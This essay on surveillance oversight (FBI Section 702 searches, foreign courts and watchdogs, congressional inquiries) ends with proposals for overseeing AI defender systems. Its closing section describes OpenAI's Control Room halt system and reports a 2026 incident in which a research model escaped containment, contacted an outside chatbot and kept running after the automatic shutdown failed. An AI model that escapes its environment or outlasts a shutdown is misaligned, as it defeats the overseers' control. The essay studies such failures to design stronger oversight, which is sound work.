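| 2025 | 7,413 distinct terms | The FBI rebuilds a filter that had escaped the count |

The table has two measures because the FBI changed its counting method with the 2022 figures. It used to count ten searches for the same email address as ten and now counts them as one, which makes the later figures smaller. The change does not explain the fall between 2021 and 2022, because the count fell by 94% under the old method and by 96% under the new one. The new method counts search terms rather than people, so an American with several phone numbers and email addresses may be counted more than once. If a batch of 50 terms includes a single American, the FBI counts all 50.

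The change to the default cannot explain the 90% fall between 2023 and 2024, because it came more than two years earlier. Justice Department officials suggested that staff were put off by the long form, the need for approval, the constant audits and the fear of discipline. Nobody has studied the causes systematically, but the timing fits that explanation. Most of these restrictions made each search slower and attached a person's name to it, without forbidding any search that the FBI could properly have made before.

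The remaining searches also seem better justified. In the year after the 2024 law took effect, the Justice Department found that 98.66% of the searches it audited followed all the rules. Its inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI was "no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years before.

The FBI's sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, even though its deputy director must approve those on politicians and journalists. The FBI told PCLOB that the likely reasons were operational need and greater familiarity with the rules, but it had not formally looked into the increase.

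The rules may also have weakened security. FBI staff told the inspector general that colleagues were avoiding searches they ought to run, and the Justice Department has heard that some read through stored messages by hand instead. This evidence is anecdotal, but PCLOB takes it seriously. In 2025, only 786 of the search terms were mainly meant to protect the American they identified. That year is not really comparable with 2021, when the huge batches were unusual, but rules that require a written reason for each person are bound to be a heavy burden on a search for victims. An AI defender that looks for victims would have the same problem. Separate rules that let it warn people but not investigate them would be better than an exemption.

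### Searches that the count missed

The totals for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department staff reviewing an FBI field office noticed a tool called the participants filter. After searching for a foreign target's messages, an agent could open a list of the people in contact with that target, pick one, and read only that person's messages. The software did not record the choice or require a reason or approval, even if the person was American. In February 2025 the department decided that each use of the filter was a new search. The FBI switched it off, rebuilt it to log each use and apply the usual checks, and switched it back on.

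Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the number of searches in those two years is therefore unknown. This is correct, and the compliance rate is also incomplete, because auditors could not check searches that left no record. PCLOB thinks the risk to privacy was probably minimal, since the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already found. That argument would excuse far too much, because every search of Section 702 data finds messages that the government already holds. The rules exist because picking out one American's messages is itself an intrusion.

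The filter had been in the system since 2014, including the years with very high counts, so it cannot by itself explain the fall. Agents may have used it more as ordinary searches became harder, but nobody can check this without logs.

According to Brennan Center (2026), the court reportedly found on 17 March 2026 that the FBI was using a second, similar tool without tracking or auditing the searches. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the ruling requires intelligence agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools". The court nevertheless renewed the programme until March 2027. In the Congressional Record for 16 April, a senator cites press reports that the government was appealing against the ruling, whereas earlier administrations had worked with the court to fix such problems.

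The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release the secret opinion by 15 May, but it refused, Wyden (2026) told colleagues in a letter that June. In September the government also missed a statutory deadline to declassify the opinion, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The fall in recorded searches is probably real, but any estimate of its size is provisional until outsiders know how much the agencies used these tools.

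### Whether a judge should approve each search

Supervisors, lawyers and auditors now check the FBI's searches, but all of them work for the FBI or the Justice Department. Just Security calls for a judge to approve each search for an American's messages, and argues that the fall in the number of searches has made this practical. Most proposals would first let the FBI check whether the American had been in contact with a target. By the government's figures, this would remove the need for a judge's approval in 62% to 98% of cases. For the 7,413 terms searched in 2025, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The surveillance court issued 278 individual orders in 2025, so it could probably handle 150 more, but 2,800 would require more judges or a simpler procedure.

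A more serious objection, Marquis explains, is that agents often search at the start of an inquiry, before they could show probable cause. Marquis suggests either lowering the standard of proof or requiring a court order only to read the results. The second seems the better compromise, because an agent could quickly rule out a false lead without opening anyone's messages.

Courts disagree on whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. According to Brookings, a federal appeals court supported the view that it does in 2019, and a trial judge adopted that view in the same case in December 2024, while the surveillance court has rejected it. One difference is that the ordinary courts heard from a criminal defendant, who had every reason to find the weaknesses in the government's argument, though this does not prove that those courts were right.

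### British councils and the magistrates

Britain later introduced outside approval for a less serious kind of surveillance, carried out by local councils. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 let councils watch people covertly to prevent crime or disorder, with authorisation from their own officers. Some councils used this power against dog fouling and litter. In 2008, officials from Poole council followed a mother and her children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled this unlawful in 2010. That year Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, counted 8,575 uses of the power by 372 councils over two years.

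Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval to use covert surveillance. They can use it only to investigate offences punishable by six months or more in prison, or a few others such as selling alcohol to children. Public bodies outside law enforcement authorised covert surveillance nearly 10,000 times in 2008–09 and about 2,200 times in 2014–15, according to official inspectors.

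This decline was not all due to the magistrates. The total includes government departments that did not need a magistrate's approval, and it was already falling before 2012. By then, councils had attracted years of bad publicity and were losing staff to budget cuts. The six-month rule probably did more than the magistrates to end the petty cases. A council officer can tell from a list of offences that dog fouling does not qualify, so the request never reaches a court. Magistrates are more useful in borderline cases, such as deciding whether a suspected fraud is serious enough to justify following someone.

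### Binding approval in the Netherlands

In 2018 the Netherlands gave an independent commission, the TIB, a veto over its intelligence services. When a minister approves a hack or a wiretap, the service cannot act until the TIB has ruled that the approval is lawful. At least two of the TIB's three members must be experienced former judges, and the third can be a technical expert, who may notice risks in a hacking plan that a lawyer would miss.

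The TIB refused only a few per cent of requests in its early years, a rate not much higher than the American court's, but its effect was greater than this suggests. The most controversial power in the new law let the services intercept internet cable traffic in bulk, and the TIB strictly interpreted the requirement that such interception be "as targeted as possible". When an official commission evaluated the law in January 2021, the services had barely begun to use the power. Technical delays contributed, but the TIB's refusals were an important reason.

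The intelligence services complained that the process was too slow for hackers who could switch servers within hours. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 lets them follow certain state-backed hackers to new servers without going back to the TIB each time. In exchange, a second watchdog, the CTIVD, can order them to stop an operation already under way, and the services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan because he thought it weakened the check before an operation began.

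Hubert had a point, because stopping an operation does not undo a break-in. But the services were also right that approval for one server is of little use once the hacker has left it. The compromise is reasonable if the CTIVD can follow operations closely enough to intervene in time. It has direct access to the services' computer systems, which the American surveillance court lacks.

### The German Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling

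Germany's Constitutional Court went further than the American or Dutch bodies and struck down the legal basis for a whole programme. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had long assumed that the constitution did not protect foreigners abroad from its surveillance. Reporters Without Borders and a group of mostly foreign journalists challenged this. They could not prove that the BND had read their messages, but the court accepted that the agency had probably collected some, which was less proof than the US Supreme Court had demanded from Amnesty International in 2013.

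On 19 May 2020 the court ruled that the German state must respect the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press wherever it acts. It required limits on bulk interception, protection for journalists' sources and lawyers' clients, and conditions on sharing data with foreign agencies. It also required continuous independent oversight, including a court-like body with the power to make binding decisions. Agencies could not withhold files from these overseers just because a foreign partner had supplied the information. To avoid a sudden halt to surveillance, the court let the old law stand until the end of 2021.

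Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council, where six senior judges approve surveillance in advance and a separate staff inspects how the BND carries it out. But the same law let the BND intercept up to 30% of the capacity of all the world's telecommunications networks, a limit so high that it may never restrict the agency. Germany publishes no figures comparable to the FBI's search counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the BND now reads fewer messages.

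In October 2024, the Constitutional Court also ruled on a defensive power, the interception of traffic between Germany and other countries to detect cyberattacks. It accepted that the threat could justify such surveillance but found the safeguards inadequate, and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to amend the law.

### Why some courts had more effect

The courts that changed agencies' behaviour could refuse part of a request. The surveillance court got the NSA to give up one kind of collection in 2017, and the TIB could reject a single operation. When the surveillance court had to choose between renewing a whole programme and ending it, it renewed the programme, as with the telephone records in 2009 and Section 702 in March 2026. The German court avoided that choice by setting a deadline. Agencies will believe a threat from a judge who can switch off one feature or one agency's access.

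It also helped when judges could get facts from someone other than the people asking for approval. The surveillance court is good at revising legal rules, but it learned about the participants filter only because Justice Department staff had visited an FBI office and looked at the software, whereas the Dutch watchdog can check for itself. Hearing someone argue against the request helps too, but that person can argue only about the law if they don't know what the agency is doing.

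The FBI's figures also suggest that a well-chosen default setting works faster and costs less than any court, since the search screen applies an agency's rules at every use and a judge reviews them only once a year. But software applies a rule only as it was coded, even when that defeats the rule's purpose. The FBI's system demanded a reason for anything it classed as a search, and for more than ten years it did not class a click on the participants filter as one. A court that relies on limits built into a tool therefore needs its own engineers to test every way of getting at the data.

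## Legislatures, expiry dates and watchdogs

A legislature can send its own staff into an agency to read the files, whereas a court usually sees only what someone brings to it. Legislators can also set a date on which a power ends, or create a watchdog that keeps monitoring the agency after they have moved on. The US Congress has tried all three with American intelligence agencies, though it inspected them very little before the 1970s.

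### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for a legislature to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators or their staff inspect a sample of the agency's work without waiting for a complaint. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens, companies and pressure groups the means to examine and challenge the agency's decisions, and step in when someone objects.

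McCubbins and Schwartz were answering critics who saw that Congress rarely patrolled and concluded that it neglected oversight. They argued that fire alarms usually served legislators better. On patrol, legislators spend many hours reviewing work that nobody objects to and still miss most of what an agency does. Alarms direct them to the problems that voters care about, and they get the credit for fixing those problems.

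This is persuasive for much of government. If a regulator refuses a factory a permit, the owner knows immediately and probably has a lawyer. But the argument assumes, as Hall and Miler (2008) put it, that "disaffected interests will invariably sound" the alarm, and people cannot do that if they don't know anything has happened to them. From 1953 to 1973 the CIA opened Americans' letters in New York and resealed them, so the recipients had no reason to suspect it.

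Suppose an agency makes 10,000 searches a year and 100 of them are improper. If half the victims find out and complain, legislators receive 50 complaints. If no victim finds out, they receive none and may conclude that all is well. An inspector who reads 200 randomly chosen searches does not depend on the victims at all, and the chance of finding at least one improper search is about

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

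Random inspection is much worse at catching rare abuses. If only five of the 10,000 searches are improper, the same sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Inspectors therefore also need to check the searches where abuse would do the most harm, such as those for journalists or politicians.

Congress's early supervision of the CIA is a good test of the theory, and *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms* (2004) examined it using legislators' archived papers. The alarms that reached Congress in those years included the 1948 riots in Bogotá, which the CIA was accused of failing to predict, and the loss of an American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. Newspapers reported these failures, but abuses at home stayed out of sight, and some legislators preferred it that way. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who sat on a committee that supervised the CIA, told the Senate in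 1956 that the problem was not the agency's reluctance to talk but "our reluctance" to ask. The Senate then voted 59 to 27 against creating a permanent joint committee on intelligence.

### How the Church Committee got its evidence

On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a committee to investigate the intelligence agencies. Frank Church of Idaho chaired it, and its members were six Democrats and five Republicans. With about 150 staff, the committee interviewed some 800 people and went through 110,000 documents in 15 months.

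The committee's staff had to negotiate with the agencies for documents, and often received briefings or censored copies first. William Colby, the CIA's director, cooperated more than the White House wanted, partly because he thought the agency would not survive a refusal. In return for access, the committee protected the names of agents and let the agencies comment on drafts, but it kept the final decision on what to publish.

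The investigation of the NSA depended heavily on persistence. L. Britt Snider, one of two staff members assigned to the agency, got almost nothing from it at first. He found a lead in papers the CIA had given to the Rockefeller Commission. They mentioned office space in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. If he had been able to read only the NSA's own files, he might never have known what to ask for. The NSA stalled until newspapers began to report on its eavesdropping. Snider then spent an afternoon at the home of Louis Tordella, the agency's retired deputy director, who explained how SHAMROCK worked.

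President Ford's administration objected to any disclosure of SHAMROCK, but Church read the committee's account aloud at a public hearing in November 1975. Ford also asked the committee to keep secret its report on CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The committee took that report to a closed session of the Senate, which adjourned without voting, and published it the same day. The committee gave way on other matters, leaving the total intelligence budget out of its final report after George H. W. Bush, the new CIA director, objected, and publishing only one of its detailed studies of covert action, on Chile.

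### Which reforms lasted

The fastest reform was an order from Attorney General Edward Levi. His guidelines of March 1976 allowed the FBI to open a full domestic security investigation only if it had specific facts suggesting that a person or group was involved in violence and breaking federal law. The number of these investigations fell from nearly 5,000 that month to about 600 in the autumn. It had already been falling for several years, so the guidelines were not the only cause.

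They were also easy to undo. Later attorneys general loosened them in 1983 and 2002, and the 2008 version let agents open an "assessment" of someone without any factual basis for suspicion. The Church Committee had wanted Congress to limit the FBI by law, but bills to do so failed in the late 1970s, and the FBI still has no charter that sets such limits.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 was more durable. The NSA bypassed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was a serious failure. But the officials who objected in 2004 could cite the statute, and Congress eventually had to vote in public to change it.

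The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. Both committees still exist, and with cleared staff and a say over budgets they can monitor the agencies as nobody did in the 1950s. But in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". The Senate's resolution also included a procedure for publishing classified information over a president's objection, which the Senate has apparently never used. Senator Wyden therefore had a lawful way to disclose the secret interpretation of Section 215 in 2011, but he needed the support of a majority of senators, most of whom did not know what the interpretation was.

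### The Pike Committee's suppressed report

The House ran its own investigation in 1975, and it went much worse. Its first chairman, Lucien Nedzi, turned out to have known about CIA misconduct for more than a year without acting. In July the House replaced the committee with a new one chaired by Otis Pike, a Democrat from New York.

Pike asked what the intelligence agencies cost and whether their work was any good, questions that the Church Committee largely left alone. His staff of about 30 examined the agencies' failure to predict events such as the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. In September, Pike's committee published part of a CIA document on that war, including four words that officials said would reveal that the United States could listen to Egyptian communications. President Ford cut off the committee's access to classified material. To get it back, Pike agreed that the President would make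 the final decision on releasing secrets.

The committee approved its final report in January 1976. The administration argued that the agreement covered the report too, and the House voted 246 to 124 not to publish it until the President certified that publication would not expose harmful secrets. "The House just voted not to release a document it had not read," Pike complained. Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, had obtained a copy and gave it to *The Village Voice*, which printed much of it in February. The House then spent months investigating the leak.

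Church's committee was more polite than Pike's and handled secrets more carefully, but its success also depended on never giving the President a veto and on its chamber letting it publish. This freedom to publish matters because Pike's investigators found that the CIA was highly responsive to presidents, whereas Church had publicly wondered whether it was a "rogue elephant". The history of Operation CHAOS supports Pike's view. When a committee's findings embarrass a president most, it should not need that president's permission to publish them.

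### Section 702 reaches its expiry date

Most legislators lose interest once an investigation ends. A sunset clause makes them reconsider a power by ending it on a fixed date unless they renew it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from those who want to remove the power to those who want to keep it. Sunset clauses seem well suited to security programmes, which rarely have a natural end.

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, and set a new one each time it renewed the law, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2026 it failed to agree on a renewal by the April deadline, so it passed short extensions. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report, describes movement in the following weeks towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking Trump's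 perceived enemies, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Even Democrats who usually supported the agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice. On 11 June Trump nominated Jay Clayton to the post permanently, but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while". The law expired the next day.

Collection continued because Congress had written a transition rule. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or instruction already in force continues until its own expiry date. The government had obtained its latest yearly approval on 17 March, about five weeks before the April deadline, so it can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired. Under such a rule, a government that renews its court approval just before a law expires can keep collecting for almost a year afterwards.

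Some legislators worried that American communications companies would stop cooperating. The companies had little reason to stop, since the transition rule also preserved their protection from lawsuits, and a company that refused risked a fine of $250,000 a day. The surveillance court had ruled in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, that it could still enforce instructions issued under that law. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told NPR that the lapse was not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove with a vote. Goitein, who wants stronger privacy protections, also considered the risk limited.

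After March, the government would generally need a court order based on probable cause for each target whose messages it wanted from American companies. The court issued fewer than 300 such orders in 2025, so most of the programme would have to end or take another form.

On 6 June, six days before Section 702 expired, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify what they might lose and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. No such order has become public. Presidents can authorise much spying abroad without Congress, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires most wiretapping inside the United States to follow procedures that Congress has approved. An order that tried to replace Section 702 there would probably face the same legal objection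 as the NSA's secret programme after 2001. It would also make the expiry date almost meaningless, because Congress could no longer end the power by declining to renew it.

Congress had given Section 702 and some of the protections against surveillance the same expiry date. When Section 702 expired, so did the rest of its part of the surveillance law, including sections that since 2008 had required court orders for targeting Americans abroad. Existing orders continue, but the agencies may now need only the Attorney General's approval for some new surveillance, as they did before 2008.

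The surveillance court's March opinion was still secret in early December. Cotton had joined the committee's request to release it, but The American Prospect reports that he objected when Wyden tried to make its release a condition of a 45-day extension. His objection left the government free to refuse the request. In October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misuse of Section 702.

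In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants the law renewed before then because he expects "a very different 702" to emerge next year. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, more than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill because it would leave too little time for debate and a proper vote. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of late November, Congress had not settled whether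 to renew the law.

The deadline has given legislators leverage. Earlier deadlines led to the 2018 and 2024 rules on searches for Americans. This one made the government's choice of intelligence chief politically damaging, and it probably hastened Clayton's nomination. But it has not stopped any collection, produced a warrant requirement or made the court's opinion public. Supporters of a quick renewal can still attach it to a bill that few members will vote against.

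The government came under more pressure in 2015, when Section 215, the law behind the NSA's telephone records programme, was due to expire. The surveillance court approved the programme for about 90 days at a time, and the NSA began to shut down collection as the June deadline approached. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act within two days of the lapse. A sunset clause works better if the permissions issued under a law expire when the law does, or very soon afterwards. Officials would have to plan for an orderly shutdown, but they could no longer treat a missed deadline as harmless.

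### Inspectors general

Legislators can't read an agency's files every week, so Congress has created inspectors general who can. Each works inside a department, has wide access to its records, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. Congress set up the first large group of them in 1978. The CIA did not get one with full statutory independence until 1989, after the Iran–Contra scandal, although Pike's committee had recommended an independent inspector general for intelligence in 1976.

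Watchdogs have done their best work on abuses that the people affected could not have reported. In 2006, a sunset clause led Congress to review expiring parts of the Patriot Act. When it renewed them, it told the Justice Department's inspector general to examine national security letters, with which the FBI can demand telephone, bank and internet records without a judge. The companies that received these letters usually had to keep them secret, so their customers never knew and could not complain. Investigators read 77 case files in four FBI offices, and in 17 of them (22%) they found possible violations that the FBI had not reported. They also found that the FBI had obtained telephone records with more than 700 "exigent letters", some of which claimed emergencies that did not exist. The FBI stopped using those letters.

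Inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them, and their superiors can make the work unpleasant. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, reported that interrogators had gone beyond the methods the Justice Department had approved. In 2007 the agency's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. Most of Helgerson's report stayed secret until 2009.

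On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were plainly unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement was meant to let Congress object before an inspector lost office, but it had little force once a president ignored it and a court would not reverse the dismissals.

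Despite the dismissals, Trump left the Justice Department's inspector general in place that January, and the office published its largely favourable review of the FBI's searches in October. The findings may be sound, but readers now have to consider whether an inspector who reached a less welcome conclusion would have kept the job.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had trouble keeping members. The 9/11 Commission recommended it as a check on the new powers it wanted for the government, and Congress created it inside the White House in 2004. One of its first members, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first report. Congress then made it a separate agency with five members, confirmed by the Senate for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same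 party.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files, interview officials and publish its findings, but it cannot stop a programme. It was influential when it had enough members. Its 2014 report helped persuade Congress to end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits the board with a major role in exposing violations of Section 702's rules.

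Presidents and senators have often disabled the board by leaving seats empty. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012. By March 2017 it had only one member, Elisebeth Collins, who had dissented from its verdict on the telephone records. The Intercept cites an Associated Press report that Collins had also drafted the FBI's looser 2008 guidelines. The board did not have a quorum again until October 2018.

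In January 2025 the White House deliberately left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without the three members it needs to conduct business. An official told its three Democratic members to resign or lose their posts, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican. In Hendrix's *Watching the Watchers*, Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, says Williams cannot issue board reports or guidance without a quorum.

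The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* describes the lawsuit brought by LeBlanc and Edward Felten, another dismissed member. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list in 2009, ordered the board to take them back. Walton held that Congress, by making the board independent, had implied that members could be removed only for good cause, though the law did not say so. An appeals court suspended the order on 1 July. It thought the government would probably win, because senior officials "must serve at the President's pleasure" unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

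Clear wording might not have helped for long. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The board's case was still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, a panel of that court considered the removal of members from two small government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). This board was probably one of them. The members' best remaining argument may be that their board only investigates and advises, whereas the trade commission enforces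 the law.

The board's staff have continued to work under a policy that its members adopted in October 2024. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which came out shortly before the April deadline, concluded that the programme was among the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that recent reforms were working. It also warned that the FBI might now be searching too little. No quorum had voted on the report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that it "should not be taken seriously", and Laperruque called it "a BethCLOB report".

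A one-member board can still produce useful facts. PCLOB's staff had access to classified files, disclosed the sharp rise in the FBI's sensitive searches, and acknowledged the privacy risks of its filter. Later in 2026, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, they said the way the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats lacked "rigor and clarity".

With only Williams left, the board can't produce a disagreement. In 2023 the three Democrats outvoted Williams and another Republican to recommend requiring court approval for the agencies' searches for Americans. Readers could compare the arguments of the two sides, both of which had seen the classified evidence. In 2026, as Congress debated the same proposal, readers heard only from the side that had lost the vote, and Williams also published an article urging Congress to renew the law. The President could change the board's position by choosing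 which members stayed, without censoring it.

Presidential control of watchdogs works worst when the president wants the programme a watchdog is examining, as Johnson and Nixon did with CHAOS. It still has a reasonable defence, because voters elect the president, who answers for the executive branch, and a watchdog nobody can dismiss might be lazy, partisan or wrong for years. A president may also want inspectors to find waste and misconduct lower down.

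Congress already has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, not by the president. Intelligence agencies have often resisted the office's auditors, so Congress would have to give the auditors a clear right to see classified files. They still could not order an agency to stop, but the agency's chief executive could not dismiss them for what they found.

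## Oversight arrangements for AI defenders

An overseer of a security agency needs to be able to find out what the agency is doing, keep their post after an unwelcome finding, stop the agency, and do so early enough to prevent harm. No overseer has had all four abilities. The table rates eight arrangements on each one. The ratings are rough judgements, because several of these bodies have grown stronger or weaker over time.

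| Arrangement | Access to facts | Independence | Power to stop | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court (Section 702) | Weak: relies on the government's account | Strong | Fair: trims programmes but rarely ends them | Before use, once a year |
| Dutch TIB | Fair | Strong | Strong | Before each operation |
| Dutch CTIVD | Strong | Strong | Strong, but only for some operations | During and after |
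| Church Committee | Strong, after long negotiation | Strong | Weak | Years afterwards |
| Inspectors general | Strong | Weak since the 2025 dismissals | Weak | Mostly afterwards |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Strong | Weak since 2025 | Weak | Mostly afterwards |
| Section 702's expiry date | Fair: depends on what Congress knows | Strong | Weak in 2026, when collection continued | On a fixed date |
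| FBI's own approvals and audits | Fair: missed one tool for years | Weak | Strong | Before each search, with later audits |

The FBI's internal checks are weak on independence, yet the largest measured fall in the use of a power came as those checks became stricter. An AI defender probably needs limits that apply each time it acts, as the FBI's did, and outsiders who test whether those limits work.

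### A closed list and an end date

Suppose a hospital group has a monitor that catches AI agents stealing patient records. To supervise it properly, the group could start by listing what the monitor may look for, which systems it may act against and what it may do to them. An entry might read "AI agents on the hospital's own network that copy patient records without permission". Anything not on the list is off limits until someone authorized to add it does so openly.

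A list of what a monitor may flag no longer limits it if the list includes a phrase such as "and related threats", or if the monitor's classifier has learned to flag more than the list contains. Overseers can test the classifier by sending it harmless messages of kinds that are not on the list. If they send it 1,000 draft staff complaints addressed to a regulator and it flags 40, the monitor's real scope is wider than its written one. The list should also name the model that runs the monitor, and replacing that model should require a new decision, since a more capable model can do more with the same permissions.

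A closed list will sometimes be out of date. If a new kind of attack appears on a Saturday night, the hospital cannot wait for a committee that meets once a month. The engineer on duty could add an entry and notify the overseer immediately. The entry would expire after 72 hours unless the committee confirmed it.

Permissions should expire too. For example, the credential that lets the monitor lock accounts could stop working after 90 days unless the hospital's board renews it. This is firmer than an expiry date in a statute, because an older order can't extend the credential, whereas one allowed Section 702 collection to continue after the law lapsed. When deciding whether to renew, the board should consider how many thefts of records the permission helped to stop, not the total number of alerts, which is easy to raise by adding common offences to the monitor's list.

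Boards can renew permissions as carelessly as legislatures renew laws, especially if 40 come up for renewal at once. Granting fewer permissions and staggering their expiry dates would help. Defenses also weaken when a permission expires, so the monitor should still be able to watch and raise alerts for a few days after it loses the ability to act. Stored data needs its own expiry date. Deleting transcripts after 30 days, unless they belong to an open case, would prevent most later reuse, though investigators would lose evidence of attacks that unfold over months.

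### Separating detection from action

A system that detects threats does not need the credentials to act on them. It can send a request to a second system, which checks the request against the closed list and then carries it out or rejects it. An intruder who takes over the detector can then request a shutdown but cannot carry one out.

OpenAI can halt research jobs through a central system called Control Room. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job asks to run the model, the software that runs it checks the job's permission and refuses. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove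 this delay. Control Room covers all of the company's frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

An incident on 20 September 2026 showed why a halt system needs frequent testing. An OpenAI research model escaped its restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. An overseer who checked only whether the monitor could detect an escape would have rated OpenAI well and missed the faulty shutdown.

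Control Room also refuses all requests if it fails or somebody tampers with it. In a hospital, the same rule could shut down patient care whenever the safety system crashed. A hospital's action system should instead lose its power to intervene when it fails, leaving the wards running while it alerts an engineer.

OpenAI's separation of the monitor from the halt system is useful engineering, but it is not oversight, because one company owns both and decides what each may do. Monitors can also pause some jobs directly, without a person's agreement. This seems right for research jobs, but a hospital's halt system needs rules that the people running the monitor cannot change.

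### Approval for intrusive or irreversible steps

An AI defender should get approval from someone independent of its operator before it reads a named person's private conversations, enters a computer its operator doesn't own, deletes data, reports a person to the police or shuts down an essential service. The reviewers should include someone with technical expertise, as the Dutch TIB can. Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes about five people. Few hospitals could afford that alone, but a hundred could easily share the cost.

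Critics object that AI attacks move too fast for this. Whether a defender should act before a person approves depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the alert is right, H the extra harm an attacker would do while the defender waits, and C the cost of acting against something harmless. Acting immediately is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If a hospital monitor's alerts are right 9% of the time, the defender's response should depend on how much a mistake would cost. Cutting one laptop off from the network by mistake might cost $2,000, so the defender should do it at once if waiting during a real attack would cost more than about $20,000. Shutting down the whole hospital by mistake might cost $600,000, so the same alert would justify a shutdown only if waiting would cost more than about $6 million.

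H includes only the harm done while the defender waits for a reviewer. If the reviewer answers within ten minutes, the damage the attacker would do over the following week does not justify the defender acting alone. An operator who uses the total damage of a cyberattack as H will greatly overstate the need for autonomy.

The documented incidents of 2026 were slow enough for people to intervene. The Hugging Face hack took days, and in September a person acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes. Future attacks may be much faster, and a worm can already cross a poorly protected network in seconds. Rules approved in advance could let the defender isolate infected machines immediately, and people could reverse this later. The need for speed is a convincing reason to let the defender contain threats without waiting for approval, but a much weaker reason to let it delete programs, since a person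 can usually review an isolated program the next morning.

There should still be a narrow emergency exception. Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise an emergency wiretap but must apply to the court within seven days, and the government generally cannot use what it collected if the court refuses. An AI defender could have a much shorter limit. If it had strong evidence of an attack in progress, it could be allowed to disconnect a whole ward's computers for one hour, after which they would reconnect automatically unless a reviewer extended the order. The reviewer would examine the whole episode within three days.

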